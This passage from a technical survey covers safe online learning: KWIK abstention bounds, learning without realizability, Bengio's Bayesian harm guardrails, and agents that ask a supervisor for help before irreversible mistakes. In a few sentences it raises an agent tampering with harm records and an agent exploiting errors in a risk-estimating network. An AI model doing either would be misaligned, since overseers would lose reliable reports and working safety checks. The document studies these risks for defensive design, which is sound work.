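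Designers rarely know the distribution of clean inputs, and without that knowledge the guarantees allow far more mistakes and wrongful abstentions. Goel and co-authors had solved this case only for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. In 2026, Edelman and Goel added linear rules in the plane, with about T^(2/3) mistakes and wrongful abstentions. Yu and Blanchard then covered every class of finite VC dimension, with errors of both kinds on the order of T^(3/4), or about 32,000 in a million rounds if one ignores constants and logarithms. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT) and proved that no learner can do better in general by more than a constant factor. With constants included, their balanced setting allows about 21,500 mistakes for d = 10 and a million rounds, compared with 480 when the learner knows the distribution.

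A designer can shift the balance between mistakes and wrongful abstentions, but the lower bounds limit what that achieves. Yu and Blanchard show that, for a certain class of VC dimension 1 and any α from 0 to 1, every learner faces some adversary against whom it makes at least T^α/32 mistakes on average or abstains wrongfully at least T^(1−α)/2 times on average. At α = 1/2 and a million rounds, that means an average of at least 31 mistakes or at least 500 wrongful abstentions. At α = 0, a learner that expects fewer than 1/32 of a mistake in total must expect to abstain wrongfully in at least half of all rounds, or 500,000 times in a million. Abstaining in every round would at most double that number.

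The exploding panel example shows why, even without an adversary. Suppose the clean inputs are random draws from a million equally likely combinations, one of which is dangerous. Always answering "safe" leads to about 0.63 mistakes on average over a million draws. To avoid that mistake, the learner must abstain on every new combination until the dangerous one turns up, which means about 430,000 abstentions on average.

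An adversary makes the situation worse by repeating it. Suppose every node in a tree has 1,000 children, and a rule is true only along one hidden path from the root. The run has 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs, and each block draws at random from the children of the path's latest known node. The adversary inserted all but one of the blocks, and the learner can't tell which one is clean. If the learner guesses "not on the path" for each new child, it makes a mistake in more than half the blocks. If it abstains on each new child until the right one appears, it also abstains several hundred times in the clean block.

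Some classes require far fewer abstentions. On the dial, enumeration makes no mistakes, and its probability of abstaining falls as it does for i.i.d. inputs, to at most 2/i on the i-th clean input, whatever the adversary inserts. A million rounds therefore produce fewer than 29 wrongful abstentions on average. Whether a learner in this model can avoid every mistake with few wrongful abstentions depends on the hypothesis class. The VC dimension alone doesn't determine this, since it is 1 for both the dial and the tree.

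The tight result for an unknown distribution also requires an *oblivious* adversary, who fixes every inserted input in advance. If a system's actions affect what it sees next, it needs a guarantee against an *adaptive* adversary. Blanchard and colleagues give such bounds, but only for classes with additional structure. For linear rules with p features, the bounds include a term of order p⁵(ln T)⁵. At a million rounds, (ln T)⁵ alone is about 500,000, so unless the constant in front is small, the guarantee is of little use for runs of that length.

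### What the learner sees afterwards

Whether these bounds apply to a real system depends on who tells it the right answer, and when. KWIK assumes that a supervisor gives the right answer whenever the learner abstains, and that the learner gets no feedback on its predictions. Sayedi and colleagues assume a label in every round, as do Zhang and Chaudhuri. The main results for mixed inputs also assume this, but Blanchard and colleagues also study *censored* feedback, as do Yu and Blanchard. In that setting, the learner sees the label only if it made a prediction. This fits a system that takes a conservative default action when in doubt and has no human to explain what it should have done.

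Under censored feedback, a learner cannot avoid all mistakes and still learn. If it must never be wrong, it can answer only where all its remaining hypotheses agree, and there the label gives it no new information. Its version space never shrinks, so it abstains on the same inputs forever. The censored algorithm of Blanchard and colleagues narrows its version space only after making a mistake. Against an oblivious adversary, its bounds are nearly as good as with full feedback, but a designer who wants zero mistakes still needs the supervisor's answers.

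In the opposite arrangement, labels arrive only after abstentions, as in KWIK, so mistakes go undetected. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. Its example is a small device that can either classify an input itself or send it to a more accurate model on a server. The paper compares the learner with the best mistake-free classifier in a finite set. That classifier may abstain regularly, so the paper doesn't need to assume that any rule fits all the labels.

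When the remaining classifiers disagree, their learner abstains with probability p, sees the label, and deletes every classifier that was wrong. Otherwise it gives any available answer. With ten classifiers, a million rounds and p = 10%, their theorem guarantees with 95% confidence at most about 5,400 mistakes and at most about 100,800 more abstentions than the best error-free classifier. A lower p leaves more mistakes undetected. If mistakes grow as T^μ, where T is the number of rounds, the additional abstentions must grow roughly as T^(1−μ), and no learner can do better.

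Another approach is to combine mistakes and abstentions into a single total loss. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) assign a loss of 1 to each mistake and a fixed loss c, between 0 and 1, to each abstention. The learner receives no label when it abstains. It chooses among K "experts", each of which pairs a prediction rule with a rule for when to abstain. After T rounds, its regret against the best expert in hindsight is at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K).

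| Setting | Label after an abstention? | Label after an answer? | What counts against the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK | Yes | No | Every abstention; a wrong answer fails the run |
| Sayedi and colleagues; Zhang and Chaudhuri | Yes | Yes | Every abstention, with at most k mistakes |
| Mixed inputs, full feedback | Yes | Yes | Mistakes, and abstentions on clean inputs |
| Mixed inputs, censored feedback | No | Yes | Mistakes, and abstentions on clean inputs |
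| Gangrade and colleagues | Yes | No | Mistakes, and abstentions beyond those of the best error-free classifier |
| Cortes and colleagues | No | Yes | 1 per mistake and c per abstention |

Cortes and colleagues observe that if their learner saw a label in every round, KWIK would be the special case in which a mistake has infinite cost and an abstention has finite cost. The definitions match, but the regret bound becomes useless well before that limit. If a question costs $10 and a mistake costs $1 billion, c is one in 100 million. With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, the regret bound is then about the cost of 3,700 mistakes, or $3.7 trillion, while asking a supervisor in every round would cost $10 million.

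## When the true rule is outside the hypothesis class

All the KWIK guarantees so far assume realizability. Suppose this assumption fails because the designers of the machine with 1,000 settings overlooked a danger. The machine is unsafe at settings of 700 and above, as they expected, but also below 50, where the oil pump turns too slowly to protect the bearings. The learner still considers only the 1,000 rules with a single upper limit.

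The first input is 500. Some rules label it safe and others label it dangerous, so the learner abstains and sees the label "safe". That leaves the 500 rules in which the danger starts between 501 and 1,000. The next input is 20. All 500 remaining rules label it safe, so the learner answers "safe" and the bearings seize. The learner gets no label after answering, so it will keep making this mistake for all 49 settings below 50.

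If setting 20 comes first, the learner abstains, sees the label "unsafe", and keeps only the 20 rules in which danger starts at 20 or lower. It then labels every higher setting unsafe, including all 650 safe ones, so the factory can't use them.

### Unanimity without the truth

A unanimous answer is correct under realizability because the true rule is among the rules that agree. The number of rules that agree doesn't matter. On a dial with a million settings, half a million rules might agree that the machine is safe at very low settings only because the designers gave each rule a single upper limit. Balsubramani, crediting Li and colleagues, notes that the ban on wrong answers makes no sense when the true rule is outside H, and that the definition must then relax it.

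With yes-or-no labels, enumeration in the KWIK protocol never empties the version space, so the learner can't rely on an empty version space to warn it that the true rule is outside the hypothesis class. The learner sees a label only when its remaining hypotheses disagree, so at least one of them predicted the label it sees.

Numerical labels can rule out every candidate in the version space. In the hidden-point problem, two distances of 5 left the candidates (3, 4) and (3, −4), which predict distances of 3 and 5 from the input (3, 1). If the label is 4, neither candidate fits, which shows that the hypothesis class H is wrong, though the learner may already have given wrong answers. The learner could abstain on every later input, but this would break the KWIK bound, which has to hold even for rules outside H. A designer who cares more about safety than about the bound would stop the machine.

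If the learner sees a label in every round, the "unsafe" label at 20 contradicts all 500 rules, but only after the damage is done. Old records are more useful because the engineers can check them before handing over control. If an operators' logbook lists 500 as safe and 20 as unsafe, they would see that no rule in H fits. They could also send a random selection of unanimous cases to the supervisor. But if settings below 50 come up once in 10,000 rounds, they would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of including one, so this has the same weakness as testing.

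A larger hypothesis class would fix this mistake. There are 500,500 rules with both a lower and an upper limit, and after the learner sees the label for setting 500, the remaining rules disagree about setting 20, so it abstains. In the worst case, enumeration needs 1,000 abstentions for this class, only one more than before. But the machine might also shake apart at settings between 300 and 350, and no rule in the larger class allows for that. Only the class of all 2^1000 ways to label the dial is certain to contain the true rule. For that class, enumeration is the same as memorization, because the remaining rules always disagree about a new setting. Memorization is practical for the dial, but not for the panel with 20 switches. Even memorization fails if wear makes a previously safe setting unsafe.

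### Agnostic KWIK learning

When the answers are numbers, the best hypothesis in H may be only slightly wrong. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, study a version of KWIK that allows a nonzero *approximation error* D, which is the largest error the best hypothesis makes on any input. ("Agnostic" is the usual term for learning without realizability.) The learner can't be expected to answer to within ε if every hypothesis is off by more than that, so its allowed error must grow with D.

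One such learner uses a modified form of enumeration. Suppose H contains 1,000 formulas for the pressure in the machine, the labels are exact, and the designers know that the best formula is never off by more than 1 bar, so D is 1.

1. The learner discards a formula only if a label differs from its prediction by more than 1 bar. The best formula therefore always survives.
2. If the remaining predictions span at most 2 bar, the learner answers with the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. The best formula's prediction is within 1 bar of that midpoint and within 1 bar of the truth, so the answer is off by at most 2 bar.
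3. If they span more than 2 bar, the learner abstains. No label can be within 1 bar of both the highest and the lowest prediction, so at least one formula goes.

The learner abstains at most 999 times, as before, and its answers are off by at most 2D. But the designers have to know D, which measures how wrong their class might be. If they assume D is 1 when it is really 3, the learner can discard the best formula and then answer confidently from the rest.

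The guarantee can also require a very large number of labels. Szita and Szepesvári find that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems. Taylor and colleagues cite a severe case from their work, in which H contains only linear rules but the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Numbers of that size can arise with 1,000 features, each +1 or −1. Two random lists of feature values agree in about half their places, and one can choose about six million lists so that any two agree in between 37.5% and 62.5% of their places. For each list, some linear rule predicts 4 for that list and between −1 and 1 for all the others. Suppose the true value is 0 on every list except possibly one, where it is 4. Some linear rule is then off by at most 1 everywhere, so D is at most 1.

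If the learner must answer within 1.9 of the true value, it has to abstain on all six million lists, because each new list might be the exception and no single answer is within 1.9 of both 0 and 4. If a linear rule were exactly right, 1,000 abstentions would be enough. With 2,000 features, the number of lists rises to about 37 trillion. Allowing an error of 2 would solve this problem, because the learner could always answer 2, but with more features the same construction defeats learners whose allowed error is a larger multiple of D.

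Szita and Szepesvári show that an efficient agnostic learner still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, as a standard KWIK learner does. The resulting behaviour can only be approximately good, because small errors add up over a plan. An agent whose estimate of each reward may be off by 0.1 can misjudge a 100-step plan by 10. The result also applies only to classes that have an efficient agnostic learner, and the lower bounds restrict which classes do.

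### A limited number of exceptions

With yes-or-no labels, a rule that is wrong about one setting has the same maximum error as a rule that is wrong about all of them. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore count exceptions, assuming that the labels come from a function that differs from some hypothesis in H on at most l inputs. For the machine with the neglected oil pump, l is 49. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) uses the same kind of assumption for learning with mistake bounds, where the goal becomes a rule that fits the data as well as possible, even if it doesn't fit all of it.

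One possible exception is enough to rule out a general zero-mistake guarantee. For example, H may contain only the rule "always safe" when one of infinitely many inputs may be dangerous. To avoid calling that input safe, a learner must abstain on every new input until the exception appears, which may never happen.

Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that, for every l, if a learner guarantees fewer than l mistakes on a problem of this kind, an adversary can force it to abstain any number of times. For some infinite classes of Littlestone dimension d, the same is true of any learner that guarantees fewer than l + d mistakes. Randomised predictions do not help, even if the learner only has to keep its expected number of mistakes below the limit.

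A learner that may make k mistakes, with k at least l, can manage with a finite number of abstentions if H is finite. Its mistakes and abstentions together number at most

e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k + 1 − l)),

where e is about 2.718. With 1,000 hypotheses and one exception, the bound is 5,436 for one permitted mistake, 257 for two and 108 for three. These numbers are manageable, but the permitted mistakes include the one that wrecks the machine. Cortes and colleagues also do without realizability, but they bound only regret.

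### Ways out proposed in 2016

Taylor and colleagues consider the realizability assumption a serious obstacle to using KWIK in highly capable systems, along with the lack of efficient algorithms for complex classes. For the tank classifier, realizability would mean that some hypothesis always gives a well-calibrated probability that an image shows a tank of a certain type. They conclude that KWIK needs significant work before such systems can rely on it in the real world.

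They would like a learner to notice when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, and to abstain on the affected predictions. Agnostic KWIK is a partial answer. They also suggest extending KWIK to richer classes such as neural networks. This would probably require different statistical assumptions, and they leave open what could be guaranteed under those assumptions.

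Another option is to use Bayesian classifiers with better priors. If a tank classifier has a variable for how much brightness matters, and its training images don't determine that variable's value, it will automatically be uncertain about a bright picture of an American tank. Without such a variable, it may be as confident as the learner that labelled 20 as safe. Taylor and colleagues say choosing the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

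They also describe a system that uses one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, instead of separate hypotheses. A useful guarantee might then require only a "grain of truth", meaning that the distribution is a mixture of a good distribution and others. If the good one has a weight of one in a million, the mixture gives every sequence of answers, even one a billion answers long, at least a millionth of the probability that the good distribution gives it. But reasoning with the full joint distribution would be intractable, so a real system would have to approximate it.

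### The most worrying plausible theory

A small total prediction error could still include one disastrous forecast. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore look for an upper bound on the probability that a particular action causes harm. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. The member who holds it may be outvoted, so the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts. The true probability cannot be higher than that.

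Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method also uses each theory's *posterior*, its weight after Bayes' rule combines its prior weight with the data. On the dial, suppose the theory with only an upper limit has a posterior of 99% and predicts no harm at setting 20, while the theory with two limits has a posterior of 1% and predicts certain harm. The average forecast is a 1% chance of harm, so a guardrail that used the average and accepted risks of up to 2% would let the machine run. The version for i.i.d. data instead uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. Here that is the theory with two limits, which predicts certain harm, so the guardrail rejects the setting.

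Bengio and colleagues prove that, from some point on, the theory picked in this way predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does. They assume i.i.d. data, a countable set of distinct theories, and a prior that gives the true theory some weight. Then the true theory's posterior tends to 100%, so eventually no other theory has a higher posterior. After that, a theory can have the largest product only if it predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, though stronger assumptions can yield rates.

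An agent that chooses its own actions does not get i.i.d. data, so the true theory may never come to dominate. But with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior still never falls below δ times its prior, which is the fact the abstaining Bayesian predictor relies on. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of the posterior to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If such a stock had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, investors could expect a profit by buying it and selling if it reached that price.

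This leads to a rule for choosing which theories are plausible enough to consult. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own posterior and those ranked above it. If the posteriors are 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1% and α is 1%, it keeps the first two. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is in the set, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts is at least the true probability.

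A simpler bound, which doesn't require the ranking, is the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. It is often too large to be useful. In the dial example, if δ is 5% and the true theory's prior is one in 1,000, the bound on the probability of harm is 200.

Keeping several theories also helps when no data can distinguish them. "Harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" predict the same observations as long as the recording works. If α is small enough, both theories will very probably stay in the set until the recording first fails. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the true theory, the agent can avoid ever tampering with them.

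Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a game with ten possible actions, each described by ten features that are either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to an action's average reward, and the agent sees rewards with random noise. The agent starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible lists. It seeks high rewards, but a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the guardrail forbids any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a limit C.

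Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended heavily on α. When α was near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. Lowering α toward 0 made the guardrail reject almost everything, which led to few deaths but little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that uses the average forecast, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The version designed for i.i.d. data was about as cautious as the one with a low α. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, since taking a 10% risk of death 25 times kills the agent about 93% of the time.

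The proven guarantee applies at the cautious end of this range, where α is small. Each list has a prior of one in 1,024, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about one in 20,000. With large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The agent's prior also included the true list, so the experiment tests the method under realizability and not when the prior omits the true list.

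### Objections to the Bayesian bound

The most basic objection is that the true theory still has to be in the prior. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio replies that the hypotheses could be computer programs of any length, with a program of L bits weighted in proportion to 2^(−L). Since programs can represent any computable function, he is confident that the set would include a correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could conceive.

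This makes it much less likely that the true theory is missing from the class, but it can make the bound extremely conservative. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior is about 2^(−1000), and a suitable α has more than 300 zeros after the decimal point. The guardrail would then have to take account of theories that the data have almost ruled out. With i.i.d. data, a thousand observations that each favour the truth two to one would offset the small prior, but an agent that avoids every doubtful action may never make those observations. A complete theory of the world would also be too large to compute with. Bengio and colleagues list bounds that need only partial explanations as an open problem, partly because such bounds might not require a single theory that gets everything right.

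They also note that, for i.i.d. data, if the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it. But the closest theory can still be wrong about the dangerous cases. Suppose every theory of the dial has a single upper limit and allows 1% of labels to be clerical errors. If settings below 50 are rare, the theory that puts the limit at 700 fits best, and under that theory each "unsafe" label at 20 is a clerical error. The other theories lose their weight, and even the most pessimistic one left predicts only a 1% chance of harm at 20, where harm is certain.

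Another objection is that nobody can compute the posterior over so many theories. Bengio proposes *amortized inference*, which means training a neural network to estimate the required probabilities quickly when the system runs. More computation could improve the estimates without more data. He worries more about the network missing a plausible theory than about it giving weight to false ones, which only makes the system too cautious. Sampling theories from the network will not reveal such an omission, because it rarely generates theories to which it assigns low probability. If the network misses the true theory, that theory cannot affect the guardrail, just as a true rule outside H cannot affect enumeration.

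Bengio proposes searching deliberately for theories that the network neglects and having it consider every theory in the scientific literature. If this worked, the system would miss only theories that humans have missed too. That would be an improvement, though it would not have helped with an oil pump that nobody had thought about. This is still a research proposal, and it comes without a proof that a trained network would find all the important theories. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the network's risk estimates, and that finding the most worrying theory for each action requires a further search while the system is running.

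Even with a perfect posterior, the bound may be too cautious to be useful. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and an agent that never tries those actions cannot refute them. Bengio and colleagues have no bound on how much this would hamper the agent. They suggest giving it a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, so it can learn that an action is safe without trying it first.

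## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

A mentor can show an agent things that it could not safely find out for itself. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two actions and two possible environments. In one environment, the first action gives a reward of 1 in every round, and the second leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. Kosoy calls a state like this a *trap*. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. An agent with no prior knowledge has to try one of them first, so in at least one of the environments it has at least a 50% chance of entering the trap.

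Most guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that no mistake is permanent, either because the agent can always recover or because it is reset after each attempt. Kosoy points out that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter.

When mistakes are permanent, an agent can't experiment to resolve its uncertainty, so it has to ask a supervisor in order to learn. If there is a safe default, such as switching the machine off, the agent can take that instead, but it learns nothing from doing so.

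### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe throughout the run. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or queries the supervisor, who then chooses the action. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs across all rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

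Suppose an agent acts for a million rounds, and ten of its actions have a payoff of 0.99 while the rest have a payoff of 1. Its average payoff is 0.9999999, but its chance of surviving the run is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality we see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from queries. Its regret is the supervisor's probability of surviving the same inputs minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the share of rounds with a query to tend to zero as the planned number of rounds T grows. The algorithm is given T in advance and is more careful from the first round if T is large, so the agent doesn't necessarily become safer as a run goes on.

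To act without asking, the agent has to infer something about new inputs from old ones. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the supervisor's action for one input is almost as good for a similar input. If a is the supervisor's action for input x, and a′ is the supervisor's action for input x′, then the payoffs of the two actions on x satisfy

|μ(x, a) − μ(x, a′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

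where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. If L is 1 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, copying the action from one to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

### Many small risks

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries an algorithm makes grows more slowly than T, its worst-case regret tends to 1. This means that on some problems the supervisor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to.

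The proof divides the inputs, which are random numbers between 0 and 1, into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe throughout. The other carries a small risk in the middle that falls to zero at both ends. Because both actions are safe at the boundaries, a coin toss can determine which one is safe throughout each section without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

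Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million rounds. The agent never queries in at least 9,000 of the sections and can only guess there, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. Together they reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of rounds. With fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask about every section. With a million sections in a million rounds, each wrong action would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with probability at least e^(−1/2), or about 61%.

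### Limiting both the number of mistakes and their cost

In this construction, the supervisor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. The class must have either finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with *smoothed* inputs. Inputs are smoothed when the adversary chooses a distribution for each input, rather than the input itself, and cannot concentrate that distribution on a tiny region.

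The algorithm works as follows:

1. It replaces the class with a finite set of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy a weight.
2. In each round, it queries the supervisor with a fixed probability p and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. This is a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm for weighting hypotheses by their record.
3. It uses the weights to choose a policy, which proposes an action.
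4. It searches its stored queries for inputs where the supervisor took that same action. If none of them is within a distance r of the current input, it queries the supervisor.
5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

A mistake here is a proposed action that differs from the supervisor's. Hedge limits the number of mistakes to about T·r^n, ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of input dimensions. The distance check lets the agent act without asking only if the supervisor took the same action on an input at most r away, so by local generalization each mistake adds at most L·r to the risk. Multiplying the two limits gives a total added risk of at most about L·T·r^(n+1).

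A smaller r reduces this risk but requires more queries. The paper sets r to T^(−2/(2n+1)), which gives a regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and queries of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million rounds with L = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates are:

| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance r within which the agent may act | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Mistakes | 100 | 2 |
| Added risk per mistake | 0.01% | 27% |
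| Regret | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Queries | 100,000 | 720,000 |

In one dimension, the agent queries at random in one round out of ten, and the distance check adds relatively few queries. In ten dimensions, it queries in almost three-quarters of rounds and may still be about 52 percentage points less likely to survive than its supervisor. Reducing that gap to one percentage point would take 10^42 rounds. The regret bound also contains factors omitted here, including the logarithm of T, which alone would raise the one-dimensional figure from 0.01 to about 0.14.

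For one-dimensional inputs, Plaut and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm whose bounds have explicit constants. Suppose the dial is continuous and has length 1, and the supervisor runs the machine below some setting and shuts it down above that setting. The algorithm divides the dial into 20,000 equal intervals. It queries the supervisor at the first input in each interval and reuses the answer for later inputs there. After an interval has been used 50 times, the algorithm splits it in half, and each half needs its own query. For a million rounds and L = 1, it makes at most 100,000 queries, and its regret is at most 0.01. These bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the settings, although thresholds on a continuous dial have no finite mistake bound. The algorithm will still make mistakes near the boundary, but they add little regret because the intervals there are short.

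### When similar inputs need different actions

A mistake can be minor only if the danger increases gradually. On the original machine with 1,000 settings, the supervisor runs the machine at 399 and shuts it down at 400, where running it would certainly wreck it. The payoff of running it falls from 1 to 0 between these neighbouring settings, so L has to be at least 1 per setting. With L that large, an answer about one setting puts no useful limit on the risk at the next. The agent would have to ask about every setting, like a learner that memorizes.

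Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization can't simply be dropped. Without it, any departure from the supervisor's policy may be fatal, so the agent must make zero mistakes. They show that an agent whose number of queries grows more slowly than T will almost certainly make a mistake in the worst case. This holds even if the inputs are independent and uniformly random and the class is as simple as the set of all intervals, which has VC dimension 2.

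In the proof, the supervisor acts differently in a single short interval, and the agent isn't told which one. If there are 10,000 possible intervals and the agent makes 1,000 queries, it has at most a 10% chance of asking about the right one. About 100 of the million inputs will fall in that interval, and unless the agent has asked about it, it won't know to treat them differently. The exploding panel example has the same structure, but with a single combination of switches instead of a region of the input space.

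Other classes of low VC dimension are much easier. If the inputs are random settings of a continuous dial, enumeration makes no mistakes and needs few queries, even if the danger begins abruptly. Some classes therefore don't need local generalization, but a theorem covering all classes of finite VC dimension needs it or a substitute. Plaut and colleagues conclude that avoiding catastrophe is no harder than ordinary online learning if the agent can ask for help. That is true of the classes they cover, but ordinary online learning doesn't require similar inputs to have similar risks.

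A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), defends the assumption with an example from medicine. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good encoding of the images would treat the two spots as dissimilar. The agent doesn't need to know this encoding or L, as long as it can measure how far a new input is from its earlier queries.

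This defence works when experts already know which differences matter. An encoding of the dial that put 399 and 400 far apart would already contain what the agent is supposed to learn. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its algorithm needs perfect distances, and compares this requirement to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

### When actions change what happens next

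The only reward in the 2024 model is survival, and the model compares the agent with the supervisor on the same inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions permanently change its situation. Plaut and colleagues answered this in 2025 for Markov decision processes that can have infinitely many states, including some that are impossible to leave. The agent has one attempt, with no resets.

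Here the agent and the supervisor start from the same state, and each follows its own path. Regret is the supervisor's expected total reward minus the agent's. If the supervisor reaches a state with a reward of 1 per round and the agent falls into a trap with a reward of 0, the agent's regret over T rounds is almost T. Unlike Rmax's guarantee, this definition includes the reward a robot loses in every round it spends stuck in a canal after driving into it.

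The 2025 algorithm has the same two parts, but almost any online learner can replace Hedge. The learner sees the supervisor's action only in randomly chosen rounds. For example, the halving algorithm makes at most nine mistakes on the dial if it sees a label in every round. If it sees a label in only one round out of ten, it may repeat each mistake about ten times before a query corrects it, so it makes at most 90 mistakes on average. The distance check limits the harm from these mistakes.

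Plaut and colleagues extend the result to rewards by relying on the fact that the algorithm never observes its payoffs. Its guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including functions built from the probabilities of moving into particular sets of states. From this they show that the agent's chance of being in any desirable set of states is never much lower than the supervisor's. The shortfall at each step is at most the regret from the catastrophe model, so over T steps the agent loses at most about T times that regret.

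This requires local generalization to hold for the transitions between states, so that copying the supervisor's action from a similar state leads to similar consequences. Regret and the number of queries are then both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds in one dimension, each is about 32,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent would have about that much regret if it had a 3.2% chance of falling into a trap at the start and its supervisor had none. In ten dimensions both are about 534,000, so the agent may lose more than half the reward and still need help in more than half the rounds.

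Both shares tend to zero, which earlier work had not achieved when there are traps and infinitely many states. But the 2025 paper says the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It suggests starting with recorded examples, so that the agent doesn't need to cover the whole space with queries.

### Bayesian agents that ask

An agent can also decide when to ask for help by reasoning about which environments are plausible, instead of measuring distances. This handles abrupt dangers, but only if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

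Kosoy's *delegative* agent considers a finite number of hypotheses. Each describes an environment with finitely many states and actions, and how the supervisor behaves in it. Kosoy assumes that the supervisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state the supervisor has some minimum probability of taking the best long-term action.

The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it still considers, the supervisor might take that action. If so, the action is safe, since the supervisor never enters traps. If not, the agent lets the supervisor act and learns from the choice. It also discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, because even one of them could make it delegate forever.

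Kosoy proves that the agent's expected reward approaches the best possible one as it plans further ahead, even if the supervisor usually does worse. The agent's planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, where γ is the discount factor. The number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4), or about 32 for a horizon of a million rounds, and the regret is then about 3% of the maximum reward. But the full bounds also grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and a supervisor who takes the best action 10% of the time, the regret bound for that horizon exceeds the largest possible regret unless an unspecified constant is below about 0.4.

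In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) allow a countable set of hypotheses, which may include every environment that a computer program can describe. Their agent keeps its most probable world-models, adding them in order until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Bengio's guardrail uses a similar set of plausible theories to limit the probability of harm.

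Suppose the agent believes that the machine produces more at higher dial settings, and that the settings become dangerous at 400 with probability 90%, at 350 with probability 6%, and at 300 with probability 4%. With β = 95%, the agent keeps the first two models and runs the machine at 349. With β = 97%, it keeps all three and runs the machine at 299.

An agent this cautious would never discover that higher settings are safe, so it needs a supervisor to demonstrate them. In each round, it samples a world-model and a model of the supervisor from its beliefs and computes the value the supervisor would achieve in that world. It defers to the supervisor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent defers 5% of the time when the supervisor's apparent advantage is 0.1. It always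 defers if its own worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the supervisor, and that the probability of a query tends to zero. This does not limit the total number of queries, because the probability may fall too slowly. They also prove that if an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause it. The event could be wrecking the machine, and the designers don't have to define it for the agent. But the level of pessimism required may depend on the event, so it could be hard to know whether β is high enough to prevent a disaster that nobody has thought of. The agent is also an idealisation, because computing its beliefs is intractable in general.

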